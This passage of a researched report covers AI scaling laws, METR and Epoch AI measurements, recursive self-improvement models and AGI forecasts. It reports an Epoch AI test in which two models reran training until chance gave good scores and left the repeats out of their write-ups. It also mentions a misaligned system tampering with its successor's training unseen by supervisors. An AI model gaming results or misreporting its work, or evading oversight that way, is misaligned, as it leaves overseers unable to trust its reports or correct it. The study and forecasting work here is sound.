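The refitted formula leaves less to gain from scaling. It puts Chinchilla's loss only 0.16 above the floor, compared with 0.25 under the published constants. But the practical rule of about 20 tokens per parameter still holds, and it agrees better with the refitted constants than with the published ones, which implied 70. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule only minimises loss for a fixed training budget. Developers who expect many users often train a smaller model for much longer, because it is cheaper to run.

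### What a lower loss buys

A developer can forecast a model's loss, a measure of how well it predicts the next token, before training it, but can't tell from the loss what the model will be able to do, which is what users care about. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, an early attempt to project benchmark scores for models larger than GPT-3, warned that the scores couldn't be projected directly from scaling laws, because the benchmarks test something other than next-token prediction.

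The published formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, about 0.06 higher than Chinchilla's. On an exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla's average score was more than seven points higher than Gopher's. The score rose from 78% to 91% in international law but fell from 37% to 32% in college mathematics. Some of that variation is noise, since each subject has a limited number of questions. Even so, nobody could have predicted from the fall in loss that law would gain so much more than mathematics.

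People also disagreed about what GPT-3 had shown. Gwern found it alarming but recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) that the prevailing reaction was disappointment at how moderately a model over a hundred times larger had improved on benchmarks. One LessWrong post, *larger language models may disappoint you*, granted that loss would probably keep falling but rejected the conclusion that this would lead to AGI. It predicted that bigger models would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 wasn't, and that "little will come of" their abstract reasoning.

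That prediction was badly wrong. By 2026 language models were proving mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. But by then developers had added a lot of training unrelated to predicting internet text, so the post's doubt about what falling loss alone would achieve was never cleanly tested.

### Counting orders of magnitude

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, tried to avoid the problem of deriving abilities from loss. His *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, adds up the inputs that produced the jump in ability from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and estimates when developers will have added that much again.

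He measures progress in orders of magnitude. He adds gains from better algorithms to gains from compute, because an algorithm that reaches the same result with a tenth of the calculation has the same effect as using ten times the hardware. He calls the total "effective compute". Further gains, which he calls "unhobbling", come from making better use of an existing model, for instance by letting it work through a problem step by step, use tools or run for longer.

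| Source of progress | GPT-2 to GPT-4, 2019–2023 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 3.5–4 orders of magnitude | 2–3 |
| Better algorithms | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| Total effective compute | 4.5–6 | 3–6, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling | from raw text predictor to chatbot | from chatbot to agent |

With five orders of magnitude more effective compute, a company that took three months to train GPT-4 could train an equivalent model in about a minute. Aschenbrenner likens GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a bright high-school student, and he expects another jump of the same size to produce something like an expert. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models would do the work of an AI researcher and speed up AI research.

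The school comparison is weak evidence for a forecast that relies on it so heavily. GPT-4 knew far more than any high-school student but couldn't finish an afternoon's work unsupervised, so it is hard to say what the next grade up would be. The sum also counts better algorithms, which are new ideas rather than scaling in the strict sense of buying more chips. By his best guess, they supply about two of the five orders of magnitude. He defends counting them because they have arrived at a steady rate for a decade, roughly half an order of magnitude a year. That's a reasonable basis for a forecast, but the forecast then depends on people continuing to have new ideas.

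Aschenbrenner uses a set of competition mathematics problems to show how often sceptics have been wrong. When the benchmark came out in 2021, its creators wrote that bigger models alone would not be enough and that the field would probably need new algorithms. Scores rose from 5% to 50% within about a year and passed 90% by 2024. But Aschenbrenner himself says that step-by-step reasoning helps on problems like these as much as increasing compute more than tenfold. The creators were therefore at least partly right that new algorithms were needed, though progress was faster than they expected.

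### The dispute over a wall

Aschenbrenner said that running out of text could stop the trend. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on over 15 trillion tokens, and a standard archive of the web holds about 30 trillion after duplicates are removed. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with a trillion parameters needs 26.5 trillion tokens and about 1.6 × 10²⁶ calculations, while one with ten trillion parameters needs 292 trillion tokens. The trillion-parameter model would take only four to twenty times as many calculations as GPT-4, so text could soon run short. Developers can repeat text, but after about sixteen passes the model learns almost nothing more from it. Aschenbrenner expected the companies to find a way round this, but admitted there was "a very real chance things stall out".

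In November 2024, the gains from scaling appeared to be shrinking. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters and Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied that progress had hit a limit.

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then, so it is possible to check who was right. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, which lets it compare models even after the older tests have become too easy. The scale sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A point has no meaning by itself, but the differences between models do. These scores come from Epoch AI's data on the leading models:

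| Model | Released | Reasoning model? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 126 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | No | 129 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 143 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 138 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Yes | 153 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Yes | 162 |

GPT-4.5 scored nine points higher than GPT-4o but five points lower than a model OpenAI had released two months earlier. Making the model bigger still produced a clear gain, but another method now worked better.

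That something was reinforcement learning, in which the developer gives a model problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics or programming. The model writes out long attempts, and the developer adjusts it to make the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. The model learns to plan, check its work and start again after a mistake. It also learns to reason for longer, which uses more compute per answer. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, two months before the reports of a wall.

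The Chinese company DeepSeek provides the cleanest comparison, because it made an ordinary model and a reasoning model from the same base. The ordinary model, DeepSeek-V3, scored 133 on the index in December 2024, and the reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 140 less than four weeks later. Leading models without reasoning training were improving by about six points a year, so the gain from R1's reinforcement learning equalled more than a year's progress. Since the first reasoning models appeared, the best score has risen by 14 points a year.

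But Epoch AI dates the speed-up in its index to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and says it only roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. Either the estimate is a little early or something else was already speeding up progress.

### The critics' objections

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, did as much as anyone to bring scaling about. Aschenbrenner's chapter opens with Sutskever's remark that "the models, they just want to learn". In November 2025, Sutskever, who by then ran his own company, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that an age of research had returned, this time with big computers. He said that models generalise much worse than people, who learn new skills from far fewer examples. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would fix this, though he didn't predict that progress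 would stop.

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has a more basic objection. He thinks a system that learns mainly from text can't understand the physical world well enough to plan in it, and he wants systems that learn how the world behaves from video. He has also argued that errors must accumulate when a model writes one token at a time. If each step has a 1% chance of a mistake it can't recover from, the model completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time and a 1,000-step task almost never.

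The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if the model can't notice and repair its mistakes. Reasoning models often can, and they now complete software tasks that take thousands of steps. LeCun's point about the physical world has held up better. In a 2025 discussion published by Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett, two of Mechanize's founders, noted that machines had made vast progress in mathematics and much less in everyday skills. One of Anthropic's models took about 72 hours to get out of an early cave in a Pokémon game, although it had read many walkthroughs and could have told a human player what to do. Erdil's explanation is that the skills nearly everyone has, such as handling objects and adapting plans, are harder for machines to match than chess or algebra because evolution has refined them over a very long time.

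In his 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that neural networks would stay unreliable until developers combined them with systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He took the reports of late 2024 as vindication. Performance has since kept climbing, so there was no wall in the sense most readers took from his title. But Marcus can fairly reply that the best models now write and run code to check their work, which is a combination of the kind he recommended.

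### How the projection has fared

The most direct test of Aschenbrenner's claim about agents is the time horizon, a measure METR introduced in 2025. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to a model. Models usually succeed at tasks that take people a few minutes and fail at those that take days. METR fits a curve to the results to find the model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time.

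By this measure, GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds and GPT-4 had one of about five minutes, roughly 150 times longer. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached about twelve hours, an increase over GPT-4 of almost the same factor. So on software tasks, the second jump matched the first nearly two years before Aschenbrenner's deadline.

The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 and has grown faster recently. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster puts the current doubling time at 4 months and another at 4.5. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four raises the horizon's yearly growth from a little over threefold to eightfold.

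The figures for the best models are uncertain, though. When METR (2026) revised its method in January, it expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of the 228 take people eight hours or more. For many of the long tasks, METR estimates how long a person would need, because timing someone for several days is expensive. A horizon at which the model fails half the time also makes it look more capable than it is. The horizon at 80% reliability is much shorter, at 3 hours and 6 minutes in METR's result from the spring of 2026.

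Aschenbrenner's forecasts of the inputs have done fairly well. In mid-2025, public estimates put the training compute of xAI's Grok 3 at about 2.5 times his forecast, and that of several OpenAI and Anthropic models somewhat below it. Total investment and chip production were on schedule, but the largest chip clusters were smaller than he had forecast and revenue grew more slowly. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), written partly with AI, counts three of Aschenbrenner's eight main predictions as on track and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. The other four are still open or too early to grade.

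His best prediction was that "a small amount" of reinforcement learning might teach models to correct their errors and think for much longer. OpenAI released o1-preview three months later. It is still undecided whether models can do everything an AI researcher does, and his forecast has a year left.

### Whether the new methods count as scaling

Whether reinforcement learning confirms the scaling hypothesis depends on the version of the hypothesis. The narrow version was that larger models trained to predict more text would become AGI. Developers stopped relying on that in 2024. GPT-4.5 illustrates why, because it improved about as much as one might have hoped but was still behind other models when it came out.

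Sutton's version is much stronger. He recommended search and learning, and a reasoning model does both when it tries many approaches and learns from those that work. DeepMind had already used reinforcement learning for AlphaGo, which first learned from human games and then became superhuman by playing against itself. Aschenbrenner had said that language models lacked that second stage. Gwern had also written of learning from "diverse experiences", which don't have to be text.

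But the broad version is also much harder to refute. If every successful method that uses a lot of compute counts as scaling, only a complete halt in progress would refute the hypothesis. The broad version is less precise, too. Developers could use Kaplan's and Hoffmann's laws to predict the loss from a given budget, but their laws are little help in predicting what another billion dollars of reinforcement learning will do. Optimists who cite the smoothness of the scaling laws as a reason to expect AGI soon are relying on evidence about a method that no longer supplies most of the progress.

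The recent speed-up may also be partly due to a low starting point. Reinforcement learning used only a small share of total training compute in the first reasoning models, so developers could multiply it many times over without building much. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share, the compute it uses can grow no faster than the total. If that is the main reason for the speed-up, the index's growth should slow from 14 points a year towards its earlier rate. It hadn't clearly done so by the summer of 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June, and the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored 161 and 162 in July, differences well within the margin of error.

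Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to work that has no checkable answer or in which every attempt takes weeks. This is consistent with faster progress on tasks where answers can be checked and attempts are quick. It also fits a result in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from a July benchmark that tests whether models get better at a complex board game by playing it. The results suggested that they struggle to learn from experience, which is essentially Sutskever's complaint. AGI needs this ability because most jobs require people to improve with practice. More scale may provide it, but no existing trend shows when.

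### How long the growth can last

Even if scaling works, it requires rapidly growing spending. The training compute of leading models has grown by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Cheaper hardware accounts for only part of that growth. By Kurzweil's figure, the computing power a dollar buys doubles every sixteen months, or grows about 1.7 times a year. Spending must therefore grow about 1.9 times a year to make up the difference. At that rate, if a leading model costs $1 billion to train, a leading model ten years later would cost around $550 billion.

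No company could pay that unless AI had already transformed the economy. The current pace can probably last a few more years, then will slow sharply unless revenue grows to match. Aschenbrenner draws the same conclusion in an addendum headed "It's this decade or bust". AGI will probably come soon if it needs only a few more orders of magnitude, but if it needs many more, it could take far longer than extrapolating today's trends would suggest.

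Investment has continued so far. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $320 billion in 2025, most of it in data centres. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's annualised revenue has also been growing tenfold each year and has passed $10 billion, with its coding agent bringing in over $2.5 billion by early February 2026. Erdil, who had expected revenue to grow more slowly, called this a more informative surprise than any progress in mathematics, because customers pay only for what they find useful. But tenfold growth can't continue for long, since two more years of it would bring Anthropic's annualised revenue to a trillion dollars.

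The physical limits on scaling change over time. In mid-2025 the largest known clusters, at Meta and xAI, each had about 100,000 top-end chips and drew about 150 megawatts. Aschenbrenner's projection called for about 300,000 chips and twice the power. Companies had bought enough chips to build a cluster that size, but finding sites with enough electricity, cooling the machines and wiring so many of them together held them back. The fast memory that sits beside each processor was also scarce, and one of its main makers had sold nearly all its output for the year. These limits slow construction but aren't fixed, because companies can build power stations and memory factories in a few years if they expect to profit.

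Spending more money can't increase the amount of text people have already written. Reinforcement learning partly gets around this limit by having models generate their own practice material. The scarce input is then good problems with reliable ways to check the answers, and developers can pay for more of those.

### Accepting scaling and fearing it

Many safety-focused people accept the case for scaling and fear AI for that reason. Some of them helped make the case. Four of the ten people who wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws, Amodei, Kaplan, McCandlish and Tom Brown, were among the founders of Anthropic. The AI Futures Project, whose forecasters worry about losing control of AI, calls METR's trend the best single piece of evidence for predicting when AI will automate coding.

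The worry follows from the scaling hypothesis, because if scaling is enough, people can build an AGI without understanding how it works. They choose the size of the network, the data and the problems, and training produces the abilities. Nobody can tell from a falling loss or a rising budget which abilities a model has, so a dangerous one could appear before anyone has thought to test for it.

Optimists see the same scaling curves as a dependable route to a very useful machine. The curves can't settle their disagreement with safety-focused writers, because they measure how well a model performs, not what it will do with that ability.

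## AI that improves AI

If AI progress depends on ever larger budgets, it will slow when money or electricity runs short. Better software is a way around that limit because it gets more out of the chips a developer already has. Until recently, people wrote nearly all of that software. Once AI does some of the work, each improvement in AI also speeds up the next one, and many forecasts of AGI within a few years depend on how strong that feedback is.

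### From Good to the modern loop

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could design better ones still. "There would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion," he wrote. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

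Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, dispute the word "unquestionably". AI might keep designing better successors but take longer over each one, because the easy improvements come first.

The modern version of the argument doesn't require a machine that surpasses people at everything. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems add to the research workforce as they get better and faster at AI research, and this workforce then builds better systems, which enlarge it further. Most of the debate concerns software, because a developer can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, while new chips need factories that take years to build. Chan and colleagues, who include senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Geoffrey Hinton,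 estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer could run the equivalent of millions of them, compared with the thousands that such companies employ now.

This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. Researchers at METR (2026) point out that some use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, some only for feedback strong enough to make growth accelerate, and others only for AI that improves itself without human help. In the first sense, it has clearly begun. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

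### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Let A be the quality of AI software, so that doubling A means getting the same result from half the compute. In the simplest model,

growth rate of A ∝ A^(p − q)

The exponent p is the return to research effort, so doubling the effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^p. The exponent q measures how much harder ideas become to find, so each doubling of A divides the growth rate from a given effort by 2^q. In the model, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling A doubles the research effort those chips can supply. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(p−q), which means growth speeds up if p is larger than q and slows down if q is larger.

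The time a doubling takes is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so each doubling takes 2^−(p − q) times as long as the one before. If p − q is 0.3, that factor is about 0.81, and each doubling takes 81% as long as the last. If p − q is −0.3, the factor is about 1.23, and each takes 23% longer. Suppose the first doubling takes a year:

| | p − q = 0.3 | p − q = 0 | p − q = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
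| Second doubling | 10 months | 1 year | 15 months |
| Tenth doubling | 8 weeks | 1 year | 6.5 years |
| All ten (a roughly thousandfold gain) | 4.7 years | 10 years | 30 years |

In the accelerating case, even an infinite number of doublings would take only 5.3 years. No physical system can double infinitely many times, so the exponents would have to change at some point, possibly early. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, which can at most double. They also consider a system with two necessary processes, where AI can improve the first but not the second. If each uses half the compute, then even if AI cut the first process's compute to zero, the whole system would only become twice as efficient. Such gains would produce a spurt, after which progress would depend on the second process.

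### What researchers have estimated

In fields from farming to semiconductors, ideas have become harder to find, and steady progress has required ever more researchers. So q is above zero, and the dispute is whether p is larger than q. Economists usually report the ratio p/q, which they call the returns to research. A ratio above one means that a fully automated loop would accelerate.

Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the ratio is about 1.25 for several kinds of software, including computer vision and chess programs. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the economy, turns this into p = 0.4 and q = 0.32. These differ by only 0.08, so each doubling would take 95% as long as the last. If the first took a year, the tenth would still take seven months. The ratio determines whether the loop accelerates but not how abruptly, since p = 1.5 and q = 1.2 also give 1.25 but differ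 by 0.3, as in the table's first column. Whether the loop accelerates at all is also uncertain, because *GATE* allows for roughly a tenfold error in q.

Chan and colleagues cite later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. If the ratio stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about eighteen months. But Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

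All these figures describe a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also estimated how strong the feedback is now, with people still involved, using Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which GPT-5 scores 150:

1. The efficiency of AI software has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and experimental compute that went into improving it. On that record, a given percentage increase in research effort eventually brings about the same percentage increase in efficiency.
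2. A threefold gain in efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score.
3. For the loop to sustain an acceleration without extra people or chips, those seven points must make AI research about three times as productive, which requires a gain of roughly 15% per point.
4. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Seven points then fall just short of doubling productivity.

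By this estimate, the feedback had about 60% of the strength it needed. The authors call the calculation very rough and say that the return per point has been rising. The fourth step is the least certain, because engineers may misjudge how much AI helps them, and a company can gain much more or less from that help than its engineers do.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on the fourth step comes from inside Anthropic, where a small METR team spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 investigating whether AI was speeding up research. As Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the team studied performance data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and staff surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

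METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice the earlier pace, though the team would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to AI, while other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

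Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers speed up. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has more than one plausible interpretation.

The published case relies mainly on an internal version of the capabilities index. Lorica notes that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and is only 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that Anthropic's released models alone could suggest a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The unreleased models make that interpretation much harder to defend. The benchmarks also consist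 largely of tasks with clear answers, so progress on work without them may have sped up less.

A doubling of overall progress would require a much larger increase in research labour, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra, who produced the biological anchors forecast, now works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her reasoning has three steps:

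1. Progress comes from both more training compute and better software. If compute grows no faster than before, software must improve two to three times as fast to double the total.
2. Better software takes both labour and experiments. If they matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times experimental compute. With no extra compute, researchers must then work at four to nine times their former speed.
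3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the necessary speed-up may be about ten.

Anthropic's staff say informally that they get about twelve times as much done with the internal models. That fits Cotra's result surprisingly well, but self-reports can be badly inflated. In February 2026 METR measured a gain of only 1.04 to 1.2 times among software developers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) note in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that METR considered its own result too low, because developers who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part. Anthropic's models have also improved since then. Even so, a jump from 1.2 to 12 in under a year is hard to believe without seeing the redacted evidence.

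The size of the speed-up matters for policy too, because Anthropic has promised to treat a doubling of progress as a threshold if automated research is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed it. METR agreed with the company in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

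A doubled pace does not prove that an explosion is under way. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the loop to an epidemic, which grows if each case causes more than one other. Gains compound if each improvement in AI leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. Otherwise they fade, though progress can still be very fast for a while. The loop can also pass this critical point before anyone notices an acceleration. METR's measurement of Anthropic's pace therefore doesn't settle which side of the critical point the company is on.

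### What AI can do without researchers

Tests in which AI has to do the research alone have had much less impressive results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a new way of improving a language model after its initial training. Human researchers had recently published such a method, called SDPO, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper, and each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time to come up with something as good.

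On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. At equal training time, the part of the gain that came from a real change in method was 15%. The method also seemed to copy techniques Sol already knew. Fable's method achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and their own reasoning showed they knew this would inflate the results. Sol's write-up left out the repeats, and Fable's mentioned them only in passing.

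Newer models that had probably read about SDPO during training did better, but they still couldn't get it to work as well as the published version. The test used only one problem, and it compared two attempts with a method that people had published because it worked, whereas many human attempts fail. But false reporting is a serious handicap for automated research, however good the ideas are, because someone has to check every result.

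The evidence from OpenAI is more mixed. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Yet OpenAI evidently finds such models useful. In its July 2026 announcement of GPT-5.6, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, the company reported that the share of research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months.

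Tasks with clear answers may also be the easier part of research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* accepts that agents now make progress where success is easy to verify, but warns that the usual benchmarks cover only such narrow tasks. It bases the conclusion in its title on two case studies, which it calls early evidence.

These findings don't contradict METR's. Someone who has good ideas and can spot a bad result may get far more done with a tireless assistant that lacks both skills. Anthropic also has newer models than the two that Epoch AI tested without prior knowledge of SDPO. But AI that speeds up people's work and does poorly on its own can take the loop only so far. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a formal model in which the growth of research capacity is limited by the slower of two rates, the growth of effective compute and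 the rate at which the remaining human-only tasks shrink. If people still have to choose problems and judge results, their time will eventually become the bottleneck, however quickly AI writes the code.

### Whether ideas are enough without more chips

An automated researcher still has to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments and similar work. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting to use them. This limit on compute is the most serious objection to a software-only explosion, because copying a model costs far less than building another data centre.

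How much a shortage of chips matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. If it can, a large enough workforce will make up for the shortage by designing each experiment more carefully or by working out the answer without one. If it can't, the scarcer input limits progress, and adding researchers soon stops helping. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, but their two models gave different results. As Chan and colleagues explain, the data suggest that software alone might drive an explosion if small experiments remain informative, but could not if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

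There are several replies to the objection:

- Developers already extrapolate from small models to large ones, as the scaling laws allow them to, and automated researchers might find better ways to do it.
- AI can sometimes predict better than people which ideas will work, which would save chips from being wasted on bad ones.
- Software that trains a model with half the compute also lets the same chips run twice as many experiments of a given size.
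- A training run can take three months or more, but developers can keep improving a finished model with further training and don't have to start again each time.
- A company with better models earns more and can buy more chips.

The third reply works only if experiments don't have to get bigger as models improve, which is the point in dispute. Accepting the last means giving up the claim that software alone is enough, and the loop can then go only as fast as companies build chip factories and power stations. METR's finding that training compute doesn't account for Anthropic's acceleration is some evidence that chips are not yet a tight limit. But a company can double its pace by using its chips better and later run out of such improvements. As Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, the part most useful for this question.

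### The premise that separates hope from alarm

Altman described the loop in *The Gentle Singularity* as a reason for hope. He wrote that the most significant thing about advanced AI may be that people can use it to do AI research faster. He called the tools of 2025 "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and imagined them leading to a decade's worth of research in a year, or even a month. He expected other loops as well, with AI's earnings paying for more data centres and robots building more robots. Even so, he thought living through this would "feel impressive but manageable", because in his view progress follows one smooth curve and people can adapt to almost anything.

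The AI Futures Project draws a very different conclusion from the same loop. In August 2026 its three forecasters had median dates of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 for AI that could replace a leading company's human programmers. After METR's assessment, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. Their most aggressive forecaster had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. They all now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

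The group's simplest extrapolation assumes that the loop gets no stronger and progress continues at its recent rate, and it still reaches a superhuman researcher by about the end of 2027. Other methods give dates up to mid-2028. But the forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate, and so on evidence that Anthropic redacted. If the true speed-up is close to 1.3, the case for 2027 is much weaker. The authors also say that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that these would change their main conclusions.

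The forecasters say it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow the development of the most advanced models, largely because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. A fast loop alone wouldn't justify slowing down, since it would also bring cures and other benefits sooner, and Altman was hopeful about research going much faster still. But if the AI researcher has aims its developers didn't intend, and they let it build its successors, people could lose the chance to correct it. Chan and colleagues describe how a misaligned system might tamper with the training of the next one, while the people meant to supervise it lose the expertise and the opportunity to notice. Lifland and colleagues also worry that China could probably steal the training method and perhaps the model itself. That concern would remain even if alignment were going well, but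 it is not their main reason for wanting to slow down.

Altman's optimism requires the opposite premise. He says that once alignment is solved, society will make mistakes but will learn and adapt quickly. This works if people can see and undo the mistakes, and if alignment is solved before AI takes over the research. His essay doesn't argue that alignment will be solved by then. Smooth progress doesn't guarantee enough time to adapt either. In the simple model with p − q = 0.3, progress is perfectly smooth, but by the tenth doubling people have eight weeks to adapt to a change that once took a year.

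Anthropic, which is using AI to improve AI, accepts that the problem is real. Its *When AI builds itself* foresees enormous good for science and healthcare but warns that full self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control. Altman's plan, which puts alignment first, would also require him to wait if alignment work fell behind. He and the forecasters could therefore agree on every exponent in the model and still disagree about a pause if they disagreed about how well alignment was going.

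## Who forecast what, and how the forecasts have fared

Forecasters have based their dates for AGI on computing prices, scaling trends and models of self-improvement, and some of those dates have passed. Kurzweil has predicted 2029 since 1999, but most others revise their forecasts, some every few months. They also rarely mean the same thing by AGI, so a date is of little use without knowing which milestone it refers to.

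### What company leaders have predicted

Elon Musk made the most clearly wrong forecast. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person by around the end of 2025, and it wasn't. On 31 August 2026 he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), Marcus argues that Musk just moved the date back. That is slightly unfair, since being superhuman at every digital task is a harder test than being smarter than any one person. But 28 months after the first forecast, Musk's target was still 16 months away, compared with 20 months at the start. By late September he was allowing for 2028 as well, as Mehta reports in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (2026).

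His longer-range forecast has also moved later. In April 2024 he expected AI to exceed all human intelligence combined in five years, and that December he put the chance of this happening by 2030 at about 100%. In July 2026 he told *The Economist* it would take about five more years, according to Népszava's *Elon Musk* (2026). That points to about 2031.

In January 2025 Sam Altman said that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. Later that year, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that 2026 would likely bring systems that "can figure out novel insights" and that 2027 might bring robots that do tasks in the real world. The 2026 forecast came true. By October of that year AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, as Todd notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

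Altman is less consistent about superintelligence. Marcus quotes him telling TIME in the summer of 2026 that a year earlier he had not thought OpenAI was on a short path to it, yet the 2025 essay opens by saying that humanity is close to building it. In a podcast released on 6 December 2026, he said that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity". Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reports no date from him, only his remark that it's hard to have a strong intuition about how quickly models smarter than people will achieve things. OpenAI had already announced the start of the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model*, 2026), so it can no longer miss a forecast date for AGI's arrival.

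In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In late 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that Anthropic was the only AI company with an official date for AGI. Dario Amodei has since become a little vaguer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he wrote that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws hold for "only a year or two longer". That means mid-2027 to mid-2028, which is several months to a year or more later than Anthropic's earlier forecast.

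Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has been the most cautious of the four. In August 2025 he expected something he could reasonably call AGI in five to ten years, possibly nearer to five.

| Forecaster and date of forecast | Milestone | Predicted date | Outcome so far | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024 | Smarter than any one person | End of 2025 | Missed | Marcus |
| Musk, July 2026 | Exceeds all human intelligence combined | About 2031 | Open | Népszava |
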